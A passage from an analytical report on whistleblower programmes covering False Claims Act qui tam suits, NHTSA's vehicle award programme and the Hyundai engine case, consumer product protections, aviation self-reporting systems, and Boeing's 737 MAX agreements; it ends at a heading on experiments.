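The failures Eckard reported were in one respect easier to prove than those Thakur reported, because a split tablet is visible. Thakur had to show that test results were false by comparing documents that only an employee could obtain. Yet both cases took about six years from filing to settlement.

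### What relators say about it afterwards

Two people's awards of tens of millions of dollars don't show what a relator should expect. In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 relators from 17 federal cases that drug makers settled between 2001 and 2009. Twenty-two were insiders, and 18 of those had first tried to fix the problem within the company.

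All 26 whistleblowers said that money had not motivated them. They cited integrity, public safety and justice, and some feared being blamed if the fraud came out. Only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit. Others went to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, and learned about the qui tam law there.

Eighteen of the 22 insiders said their companies had pressured them after they complained, and 13 relators, including outsiders, reported stress-related illness. The relators' awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Many thought this too little for the years and careers they had lost.

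All 26 relators in the study had won, so the typical relator probably does worse. Winners also have an obvious reason to play down money as a motive, especially to a researcher. Most of the big drug cases of the period concerned marketing or pricing rather than contaminated tablets. Even if all 26 were telling the truth, the awards could still matter a great deal, because an employee who cares only about patients still needs a lawyer, and lawyers take these cases for a percentage.

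### Whether paying more brings better cases

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had revealed 17 percent of them. In health care, where the government is a big customer and qui tam awards are available, employees had revealed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in industries where such awards are not available.

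Awards are a plausible cause of this large gap, but health care also differs from other industries in other ways. It employs many licensed professionals with duties to patients, and it has more rules to break. The sample also includes only exposed frauds. The researchers checked whether the health care cases were more often frivolous, as critics of awards would predict, and found no evidence that they were. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee claimed to have lost the job, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly.

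In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared the effects of appeals court rulings that changed how much False Claims Act relators could expect to gain in some parts of the country but not in others. When the expected gain rose, people filed more suits and the government investigated them for longer. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlement.

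If higher awards had mostly attracted opportunists, the Department should have joined a smaller share of the suits. This is the best available evidence that larger awards under this law can bring out more reports without lowering their quality. It isn't conclusive, because companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid a trial, and because the study measures all fraud on the government, counting a tip about contaminated ointment the same as one about inflated invoices.

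### Record suits and a constitutional challenge

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports the highest annual total in the law's history. Qui tam suits produced more than $5.3 billion of that total, and health care cases, which overlap with them, accounted for over $5.7 billion. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits, about a third more than the previous record of 980. The Department doesn't report how much of the money came from cases about unsafe products.

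The following year looks weaker. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts a little over $1.8 billion in the first half of 2026, including a settlement of more than $500 million over customs duties. A few large cases account for much of these totals, as they do for the SEC's.

Defendants have been trying to end relator suits altogether. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida, sued her employer and several Medicare insurers in 2019, alleging that they made patients look sicker than they were to collect higher payments. The government declined to join, and she litigated alone for about five years. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed her case, becoming the first to hold that the qui tam provisions violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The judge reasoned that a relator wields so much government power that she is an "officer" of the United States,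 and that Zafirov had not been appointed as one.

The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that a relator is not an officer because she does not hold a continuing position. She serves for one case, earns a single payment if she wins, and can give up with no penalty except losing her share. An office continues after its holder leaves, but in nearly all circumstances nobody can replace a relator.

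The court did not decide the defendants' two other objections, that only the president may exercise executive power and that private suits interfere with his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. It sent those arguments back to the trial court, as National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* explains. The defendants had until November 30 to ask the Supreme Court to step in, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The law firm Seyfarth counts three justices who have shown interest in the question. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes the same challenge in *Penelow v. Janssen*, an appeal over the marketing of HIV drugs after a jury sided with the relators.

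If the challengers won, the government could still sue drug companies itself, and employees could still send it evidence. But an employee could no longer continue a case that the Department declined, and being able to do so is the main advantage a relator has over someone who sends the SEC a tip.

### More dismissals by the government

The Justice Department can dismiss a relator's case over her objection once the court has offered her a hearing, but it seldom did so in the past. Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026) reports a speech in which Brenna Jenny, a senior official in the Department's Civil Division, signalled a renewed willingness to use this power. In an April letter, Grassley (2026) asked the Department to confirm figures attributed to Jenny of 25 dismissals in 2025, compared with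 about six a year under the previous administration.

Accounts differ on whether the Department sought or obtained 25 dismissals. Either way, that is few compared with 1,297 new suits. The growth in suits would explain part of the fourfold rise, but not all of it.

On September 18, 2026, the Department began requiring its lawyers to assess dismissal whenever they recommend declining a case. Jones Day's *DOJ Announces Significant Changes To Justice Manual* (2026) notes that the instruction changed from "should also consider" dismissal to "will in each case assess" it. One recognised ground for dismissal used to cover only suits that lacked merit on their face. It now covers "meritless qui tams" without that limit, so the Department could investigate a plausible complaint, fail to substantiate it and then end the case. According to the manual, however, many declined suits will not warrant dismissal,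 because the Department often stops investigating before it knows whether a claim is true.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Hopeless suits cost the company and the government money, and they can set bad precedents for stronger suits. The Justice Department has also promised faster decisions on complaints about state-run benefit programmes in *Civil Division Moves to Fast-Track Benefits Fraud Enforcement*. Relators with weak cases benefit from learning this within months instead of years.

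Grassley worries more about dismissals unrelated to merit. He says an agency may withhold its support because it is embarrassed at having missed the fraud or does not want outsiders examining its decisions. At an earlier hearing, he described a case that the Department stopped after nine years.

Jeff Campie, a former quality manager at Gilead, sued on the government's behalf, alleging that the company had used ingredients from an unapproved factory in China and concealed failed tests. The government declined to join the suit. An appeals court let it proceed in 2017, but the following year the government told the Supreme Court that it would seek dismissal, partly because both sides would demand documents and testimony from the FDA. That objection would have applied even if Campie's lawyers had excellent evidence about the ingredients. The risk that the government will seek dismissal is highest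 when an insider knows that the regulator had warnings and did little about them, because the regulator's conduct would be at issue along with the company's.

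## Car safety: the Hyundai engineer and the vehicle whistleblower programme

Most cars go to private buyers, so an engineer who knows of a dangerous fault in a car usually can't sue under the False Claims Act. In December 2015 Congress created a separate award programme for the car industry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, can now pay insiders a share of the penalties that result from their reports. The first person it paid was Kim Gwang-ho, a South Korean engineer.

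### Kim Gwang-ho and the Theta II engine

Kim had worked at Hyundai for 26 years when he reported faults in its Theta II engine. Parts such as the connecting rods could break, causing the car to lose power while moving. In the worst cases, the broken parts punctured the engine block, and leaking oil caught fire. Hyundai had recalled some American cars in 2015, but NHTSA later concluded that the company had acted late and reported inaccurately. Hyundai's affiliate Kia sold cars with similar engines and did not recall them until 2017.

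NHTSA's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* finds that Kim raised his concerns inside Hyundai and was "rebuffed". In August 2016 he went to NHTSA's office with company documents. In several interviews over the next few years, he explained how a quality team at the Korean parent company fitted into recall decisions. NHTSA deals mainly with the companies' American subsidiaries, and it thinks it probably would not have learned some of this without him.

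Kim also went to the South Korean authorities. In May 2017 the transport ministry ordered the two companies to recall 240,000 vehicles, according to Reuters' *Hyundai and Kia Will Recall 240,000 Vehicles After Whistleblower Complaint* (2017). It was the ministry's first compulsory recall for either company. Within a week NHTSA opened two investigations into whether the American recalls had come too late and covered too few cars.

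By then Hyundai had dismissed Kim, accusing him of leaking trade secrets, and had taken legal action against him in South Korea. The American immunity for confidential disclosures to officials applies only to American trade-secret law, so he could not use it as a defence there. South Korea later recognised him as a public interest whistleblower. Moon's *Hyundai Engine Defect Whistleblower Instructor Kim Kwang-ho "Reported for Customer-First Value"* describes a talk Kim gave to the country's anti-corruption investigators, titled "Lonely Decisions and Half Success".

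Kim told Moon that he wanted to end illegal practices in how Hyundai handled recalls. He was also open about the money, unlike the drug company relators, who all denied that it had motivated them. *Hyundai Motor whistleblower, $24 million in hand, plans to help others* (Yang, 2021) reports that he had been almost certain of ample compensation and expected it to outweigh what he would sacrifice in South Korea. It was brave to count on this in August 2016, when the American law was eight months old and NHTSA had neither written rules for awards nor paid any.

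### How $210 million became $24.3 million

In November 2020 Hyundai and Kia settled with NHTSA through consent orders that set penalties of $210 million, only part of which was cash for the government.

| | Hyundai | Kia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the government | $54m | $27m | $81m |
| To be spent on safety measures | $40m | $16m | $56m |
| Deferred, due only after further violations | $46m | $27m | $73m |
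| Total | $140m | $70m | $210m |

The law allows an award of 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. NHTSA had collected $81 million and gave Kim the maximum award of $24.3 million, less than 12 percent of the headline figure.

Kim had asked for $41.1 million, or 30 percent of the combined cash and safety spending, plus a share of any deferred penalties that later came due. He argued that the $81 million was more than enough to pay him. NHTSA replied that the law caps awards at 30 percent of what it collects, and that under his method a whistleblower could receive more than the government did. In some earlier settlements, the government had collected 30 percent or less of the total penalty.

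NHTSA promised the engineer 30 percent of any safety money the companies failed to spend and had to hand over. It made no promise about the deferred penalties, because those would depend on new violations that a different whistleblower might report.

### The 2015 law and the 2024 rule

Congress told NHTSA to write rules for the programme within 18 months. The agency proposed them in April 2023 and adopted them in December 2024 without substantive changes, according to Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA Promulgates Final Rule on Whistleblower Program* (2025). Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* reports that the agency then delayed enforcement until March 20, 2025 so that the new administration's officials could review the rules.

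The final rule covers current and former employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, part suppliers and dealerships, in any country. The battery engineer would qualify if her employer supplies packs to car makers. So would a mechanic at a used-car dealer who keeps seeing the same fault. The information must concern a defect or a breach of a safety standard or reporting duty, and the problem must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

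NHTSA must collect more than $1 million before it can pay anyone, and only penalties under the vehicle safety law count. A criminal fine for wire fraud doesn't count, nor does compensation that a car maker pays to victims. Even when a whistleblower meets every condition, NHTSA may decide to pay nothing, whereas the SEC must pay at least 10 percent. Lawyers for whistleblowers asked NHTSA to give up this discretion. NHTSA refused, saying that Congress had explicitly granted the discretion and that it would matter only in rare cases.

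Someone who took part in a violation can sometimes collect an award. The rule excludes anyone convicted of a related crime in an American court, and anyone who deliberately caused the violation "without direction" from the company. An engineer who signed a false certificate on a manager's orders would therefore remain eligible unless a court convicted her, though the programme offers her no leniency.

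The rule on internal reporting is stricter than the SEC's. If the company has a reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, a whistleblower who doesn't use it first loses the award. The exceptions cover someone who reasonably believes that using it would bring retaliation, or that the company already knows about the problem, and NHTSA can waive the requirement for good cause. The second exception matters most when managers are hiding a fault. The battery engineer's superiors already have her test results, so she could go straight to NHTSA. The exceptions therefore remove much of the danger that Buccirossi and colleagues saw in compulsory internal reporting.

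Hyundai asked NHTSA to tighten the terms by requiring employees to report internally in every case, then wait while the company decided whether to report the problem itself. NHTSA answered that a company can fix a fault just as quickly when the regulator also knows about it. Hyundai also asked NHTSA to exclude anyone convicted by a foreign court. That would have given a company a strong reason to press charges in its home country against a whistleblower like Kim, and NHTSA limited the exclusion to American convictions.

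NHTSA must keep secret any information that could reasonably identify a whistleblower. It may disclose that information if the whistleblower consents in writing, if it also receives the information from another source, or if a company has to see it in a public proceeding. This duty covers only people who report a serious danger, and NHTSA judges how serious the danger is after reading the report, though the agency says it intends to protect other insiders as well. Whistleblowers can file anonymously through a lawyer, as they can at the SEC. Unlike the SEC, NHTSA publishes much of the material from its defect investigations, so a careless release could identify the source.

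The rule has no equivalent of the SEC's ban on silencing clauses, although the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto asked for one. NHTSA agreed that contracts which keep safety information from it are contrary to public policy, but said that it can't advise people about their own agreements and that anyone who needs advice should hire a lawyer. It estimated that five people a year would do so, including people who then decide not to report, for two hours each at $532 an hour. The bill of about $1,000 is small compared with a possible award, but an employee has to pay it before knowing whether NHTSA will open an investigation.

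### One award in ten years

In March 2026, NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page still listed only Kim's award. The agency received about 300 submissions between the law's enactment and the final rule, and in some of those years it collected no penalty above $1 million.

A 1 in 300 chance of an award as large as Kim's would be worth $81,000 on average. That is a little less than the $100,000 in the battery engineer's hypothetical calculation, although Kim's award was more than ten times the size of the one she assumed. The comparison is rough because NHTSA counted almost anything that looked like a whistleblower's report, including phone calls and complaints from its website. An engineer with test data has a better chance than most of those people, but no report can earn an award in a year when NHTSA fines nobody.

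NHTSA expected the rule and further awards to make the programme better known. It predicted about 50 submissions a year and one or two cases with penalties large enough for an award. The agency has no separate whistleblower office and no award fund like the SEC's, so it pays each award out of the penalty in that case.

### Consumer products: protection without an award

If the battery packs go into electric bicycles instead of cars, the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates them. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 protects employees who report hazards in household goods from retaliation, but it provides no reward for the information. The engineer could therefore receive millions of dollars for reporting a fire risk in a pack used in cars, but nothing for reporting the same risk in the same pack used in electric bicycles.

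Employees in both industries have 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received* and its later figures together cover the consumer product law from its first year and the vehicle law from its first case. The vehicle law has more decisions than cases because OSHA counts a separate decision for each employee.

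| | Consumer products, fiscal 2008–2023 | Vehicles, fiscal 2013–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened | 82 | 57 |
| Decisions | 77 | 62 |
| OSHA found for the employee | 1 | 0 |
| Settled | 9 | 15 |
| Dismissed | 54 | 29 |
| Employee took the case to federal court | 7 | 8 |
| Employee withdrew | 6 | 10 |

OSHA almost never rules for the employee under any of the laws it enforces, so settlements are a better measure of success. Settlements made up about 23 percent of all its whistleblower decisions from fiscal 2008 to 2018. The share was similar for vehicle cases, at 24 percent, but only 12 percent for consumer product cases.

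Five cases a year is very few for an industry whose products include most of what is in an American home. Employers may rarely punish people who report hazards, but it is equally possible that employees don't know about the law or stay silent because they expect to lose. These figures also leave out some complaints. Bloomberg Law expected about two-thirds of the 9,566 complaints to OSHA in fiscal 2018 to close without a full investigation, for reasons such as a missed deadline. An employee of a listed company may also prefer to complain under Sarbanes-Oxley, which produced 106 cases in fiscal 2023, compared with two under the consumer product law.

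The vehicle figures are just as hard to interpret. OSHA opened 39 vehicle cases in fiscal 2016 through 2023, a period when NHTSA received most of its 300 or so submissions. Perhaps confidentiality worked and most employers never learned who had reported them. Or perhaps many insiders had already left, or had lost their jobs and didn't think a complaint was worth the trouble. A survey of people who contacted NHTSA could help distinguish between these explanations, but it would not include people who knew of a defect and told nobody.

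### The award comes years after the recall

A safety regulator wants the recall before anyone is hurt. Hyundai and Kia had both announced new American recalls by mid-May 2017, about nine months after Kim's first visit. The consent orders came more than four years after that visit, and his award more than five. He had to wait without knowing whether NHTSA would fine anyone.

The delay matters more because the award depends on a penalty rather than the recall, and a company that recalls promptly may owe no penalty. Suppose the battery engineer goes to NHTSA in the week when the first pack catches fire, and her employer recalls the packs a few days later. Nobody is hurt, the company has broken no reporting rule, and she gets nothing. If she instead waits a year while her managers hide the results, and the company then pays a $40 million penalty, she could receive between $4 million and $12 million,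 but drivers would have spent that year in dangerous cars.

She would be taking a risk by waiting. A colleague could report first, and the rule excludes later whistleblowers who rely on the same facts. NHTSA could also learn of the fires from drivers' complaints. But the rule doesn't list delay as a reason to reduce an award. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, proposed adding it, but NHTSA declined to list any reasons for reductions, though it can still consider the public interest. The SEC does reduce awards for delay, yet late reports do more permanent harm in NHTSA's field, because deaths can't be reversed the way investors' losses can be repaid.

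The form of the penalty causes a similar conflict. Hyundai had to spend $40 million of its penalty on a testing laboratory and better analysis of safety data, which may protect drivers more than a payment to the government would. But every dollar that NHTSA moves from cash to safety work reduces the whistleblower's award. If the battery company agreed to a $12 million penalty and had to spend $11.2 million of it on new testing equipment, NHTSA would collect only $800,000. That is below the threshold for an award, so the engineer would get nothing, even if the settlement was good for drivers.

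Congress could fix part of this by paying a fixed sum whenever an insider's report leads to a recall, whether or not a fine follows. The Justice Department's new fraud programme similarly pays when prosecutors file charges. NHTSA would need a separate fund, since a prompt recall produces no penalty to pay from. It would also have to judge whether the company would have recalled the cars anyway, and employees might rush to claim credit for recalls already under way.

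Non-admission terms in defect reports help only the company. For employees, protection from punishment suits early reporting better than awards do, because it can apply from the day of the report. Aviation relies on limited immunity for this reason. The vehicle programme might still lead to earlier recalls indirectly, if managers who have heard of Kim's $24.3 million award decide that they can't keep a defect secret. There has been only one award so far, so nobody can measure whether that happens.

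## Aviation: limited immunity for people who report their own errors

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers make small mistakes in their everyday work, usually without hurting anyone. These mistakes are useful warnings, but someone who admits one risks a fine or the loss of the licence they need to work. Since the 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has waived many of these penalties for people who report promptly, though it does not pay them for reporting.

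### Why NASA collects the reports

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

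The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but aviation groups refused to support it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA was also asking people to report their own errors to the agency that could punish them. It therefore turned to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

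The current terms, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), give a pilot two separate protections. The FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. And if the FAA learns of her mistake some other way, it waives the fine or licence suspension, provided that:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
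- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its analysts delete anything else that could identify her. NASA makes exceptions for crimes and accidents, and passes on those reports with the names included. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator.

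### The airlines' own programmes

American Airlines set up the first Aviation Safety Action Program in 1994. By the end of 2008, more than 70 operators had nearly 170 such programmes between them, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). Employees report to the airline, and a committee decides whether to accept each report. Its members are a manager, an FAA inspector and an employee representative, usually from the union.

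Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), all three committee members must agree to accept a report and must agree on what the employee should do to correct the problem. If they disagree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides. The committee must reject reports of reckless or intentional violations and reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, controlled substances, substance abuse or intentional falsification, which the FAA calls the "Big Five".

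### One pilot's mistake, reported twice

Suppose a first officer is cleared to descend to 11,000 feet but hears 10,000 and descends too far. No other aircraft is nearby, and the captain doesn't notice. That evening the first officer reports her mistake to NASA and to her airline.

Two NASA analysts screen the report within five working days. If other crews have misheard the same instruction, NASA can alert the FAA without revealing who wrote in. The FAA already knows about this deviation because the controller reported it. The FAA can investigate and formally find that she broke the rules, but once she produces her dated strip, it can't fine her or suspend her licence. The finding does, however, prevent her from using the waiver again for five years.

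The airline's committee can spare her the finding too. If the committee accepts her report, the FAA takes no action against her as long as she completes any retraining the committee prescribes. Her airline can't use the report to discipline her, although it can act on evidence it obtained independently. The committee may also invite the captain to report. If he does, he can get the same protection she did, unlike the second member of a cartel to confess. If he refuses, the committee refers his possible violation to the FAA.

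| What the pilot did | NASA's system | The airline's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard a clearance | The FAA imposes no fine or suspension | The FAA takes no action if she completes the retraining |
| Knowingly skipped a required check | The FAA may punish her, but can't use the report to do it | The committee rejects the report, and the FAA may use the basic facts to start its own investigation |
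| Flew while drunk | NASA sends the report, with her name, to the Justice Department and the FAA | The FAA and the airline may use the whole report against her |
| Had an accident | NASA sends the report, with her name, to accident investigators and the FAA | The rules don't automatically exclude it |

The treatment of accidents in these programmes has caused problems. In January 2006 a contract mechanic died in El Paso while two pilots ran an engine to help him trace an oil leak. The pilots reported the accident to their airline's programme within a day, and the programme's committee accepted the report. When an FAA inspector complained confidentially about the decision, the FAA's representative on the committee, who had once flown for the airline, passed the complaint to the airline and the union.

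The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) argued for excluding accidents from the programmes, since investigators examine them anyway. The FAA replied that pilots might be more candid with the committee than with investigators. The auditors have the better argument, because the programmes exist to uncover events that would otherwise stay hidden, and regulators would learn of a death at an airport gate without a voluntary report.

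### Reports that led to repairs

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the program's early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. Fear of punishment can't explain all of these reports, because about 42 percent involve no infraction, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

Some of the clearest evidence that these reports help comes from small, specific fixes. On a moonless night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then directed him over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. The pilot had to ask at least three times before anyone told him the minimum. Eisenbraun notes that the pilot's report was the second of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. In 2023 NASA forwarded a report to the FAA that a chart and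 the controllers' map showed different directions for the same holding pattern near Chicago. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and promised to correct the charts.

In these cases, one can trace the hazard from the report to the person who fixed it. NASA also credits its reports with contributing to much larger changes, such as the 1981 rule against cockpit distractions during critical parts of a flight, but many other people pushed for those changes too.

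From 2014 to 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or roughly one for every 600 reports. It cannot require anyone to act on an alert, but it also uses the reports for research and training. Reports to the airlines' programmes also do not always lead to fixes. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that at one airline, 310 employee reports filed in one quarter led to three safety improvements. At another, crews kept missing checklist items for three quarters in a row, although the airline had identified this as its most serious problem in the first quarter.

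### Why the counts don't measure safety

Over one ten-year period, air traffic controllers sent at most 1,689 reports a year directly to NASA. In 2010, they filed 8,474 under a new programme for controllers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The increase came from a better reason to report or an easier way to do it, not from a fivefold rise in carelessness.

Air traffic also affects the number of reports. NASA's intake fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic reduced flying. Dividing the reports by the number of flights would correct for that but not for changes in people's willingness to report. Several people may also report the same event. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports it receives.

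The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because either a rise or a fall can be good news. Organisations tend to read the totals optimistically. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as quoted in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. When charter operators' reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, the Air Charter Safety Foundation suggested in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) that safety might have improved, though it conceded that fewer people might be taking part.

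### What happened when the terms changed

From 1968 to 1971 the FAA collected reports of near-collisions, at first offering immunity to people who reported. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, and reports then fell so low that it abandoned the program. When NASA's system opened in 1976, reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun treats both episodes as support for immunity, relying on testimony from aviation groups that wanted to keep it. But the FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975, so sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA may explain more of the 1976 rise than immunity does.

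In 1979 Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

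After protests from aviation groups and a congressional subcommittee, the FAA kept the waiver but narrowed it to protect only the person who filed the report. Previously, one person's report had protected everyone involved in the incident. Reports still grew from about 5,500 a year to more than 100,000, partly because of online filing and airline programmes that send NASA copies of their reports. Narrow immunity therefore seems to be enough to get people to report when they trust the recipient. It also gives each crew member a reason to file, which raises the number of reports without any increase in errors.

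The airline programmes were less stable. Delta's pilots left theirs in 2006, and the pilots' programmes at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in 2008. Unions and managers disagreed about when an airline could penalise a pilot who had reported a mistake, and many pilots regarded even extra simulator training as punishment. Delta's programme returned after about two years. Airline crashes are too rare to show whether flying with Delta was more dangerous in the meantime. The FAA has since dropped the rule that each programme expired every two years unless all parties renewed it, but any party can still leave.

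Courts can also weaken the promise of confidentiality. In 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. A federal judge upheld an order to release reports from the airline's programme because Congress had never passed a law to keep them confidential. NASA's method is safer in this respect because a court can't order the agency to hand over names it no longer has.

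### What these systems missed at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, according to Daily Sabah's *US strikes deal letting Boeing avoid prosecution, DOJ says* (2025). In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) records that two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new model. In January 2017, a Boeing employee emailed the group about its draft report and asked it to "Delete MCAS", according to the Department of Justice. Boeing estimated that avoiding full simulator training would save $243.6 million. Other employees had told different FAA officials about MCAS's expanded role, but the group that set the training was not fully informed.

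Immunity for honest mistakes offered little to anyone at Boeing. Deceiving the FAA is deliberate and can be a crime, so NASA would have forwarded a confession with the person's name attached. An engineer who had only witnessed the deception had committed no violation for the FAA to forgive. She had more reason to fear Boeing, which the FAA's waiver doesn't bind. Airline pilots could report only what they saw in the cockpit. After the first crash, some complained to NASA about how little information their manuals contained.

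John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, said that workers had left metal shavings near wiring and lost track of defective parts. He too was reporting other people's conduct, so he needed protection from retaliation rather than immunity.

The main aviation retaliation law is part of AIR21, a statute passed in 2000. An employee has 90 days to complain to OSHA, half the time a car worker has, and can win reinstatement, back pay and damages. Congress borrowed AIR21's two-step test for Sarbanes-Oxley, but it also let Sarbanes-Oxley claimants go to federal court if the Labor Department takes more than 180 days, which AIR21 does not allow. Barnett filed his complaint against Boeing in January 2017. OSHA rejected it, and he appealed to a Labor Department judge. The case was still undecided in March 2024, more than seven years after he filed it, when he died during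 a week of depositions. Police concluded that he had taken his own life. Boeing denied retaliating against him.

After the MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act explicitly added aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers to AIR21 and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also led to the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule that requires manufacturers to run formal systems for finding and managing hazards. These systems must let employees raise safety concerns with management without fear of reprisal. The act did not create an award or a route to federal court.

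### Boeing's two criminal agreements

| | January 2021 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Deferred prosecution agreement | Non-prosecution agreement |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million |
| Compensation for victims' families | $500 million | Another $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Required spending on compliance, quality and safety | No fixed sum | At least $455 million |
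| Oversight | Boeing reports to prosecutors | Boeing also hires an independent consultant |

In 2021 Boeing got no credit for voluntary disclosure, because it hadn't come forward in time. It got only partial credit for cooperating, because its response had frustrated the investigation for the first six months.

Both agreements require Boeing to disclose what it knows, identify witnesses and use its "best efforts" to make current and former staff available for interviews and sworn testimony. Boeing must also report any evidence that its employees have defrauded a regulator or an airline. But prosecutors made their promises to the company, so the agreements give no immunity to employees whom Boeing produces as witnesses. Prosecutors charged one of the two technical pilots, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

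In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the first agreement by failing to run an adequate programme for preventing and detecting fraud. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admits the facts, accepts that they amount to a crime and may not contradict them in public. The SEC's abandoned no-deny rule was similar, but the SEC imposed it on people who had admitted nothing. A judge dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, and a week later some of the families asked an appeals court to intervene, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

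### What depends on the profession

The waiver is valuable to a pilot because the FAA can stop her from working by suspending her licence. If the battery engineer records a test temperature wrongly, she has no licence for NHTSA to suspend, so the agency has little to waive. She worries more about her employer, and only the airline programmes restrict what an employer may do with a report.

A union helps by giving the pilot a representative on the committee who doesn't answer to management, and it can withdraw from the programme if the airline breaks its promises. Airlines without a union can still run a programme, because the FAA requires a union representative only where there is a union, and outside organisations can help smaller operators run theirs. But an employee without a union has to find someone else she trusts to argue for her.

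The number of similar mistakes may matter most. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, so a report of a misheard clearance doesn't identify the pilot once the identifying details are removed. If only six people know about the battery fires, they could still identify the engineer after her name is deleted. Repeated reports also make up for the lack of verification, as when a second pilot described the same danger near Las Vegas. A single report of a hidden defect needs an investigator, whose questions may reveal who sent it.

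A system in which a neutral body receives reports and destroys the names of the people who filed them doesn't require licences or unions. It could work in a large test laboratory where technicians often mislabel samples or skip steps and would rather not tell their supervisor. It would do much less for the battery engineer, whose supervisors already have her results and have chosen to hide them.

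## Experiments on protection, rewards and silence clauses

The rules for securities, drugs, cars and aircraft each combine several terms, so their records rarely show which term led anyone to report. Some researchers have tested one term at a time in laboratory games, where they can also see the misconduct that nobody reported. Others have followed workers after a state changed one rule.

### Protection brings out true and false reports

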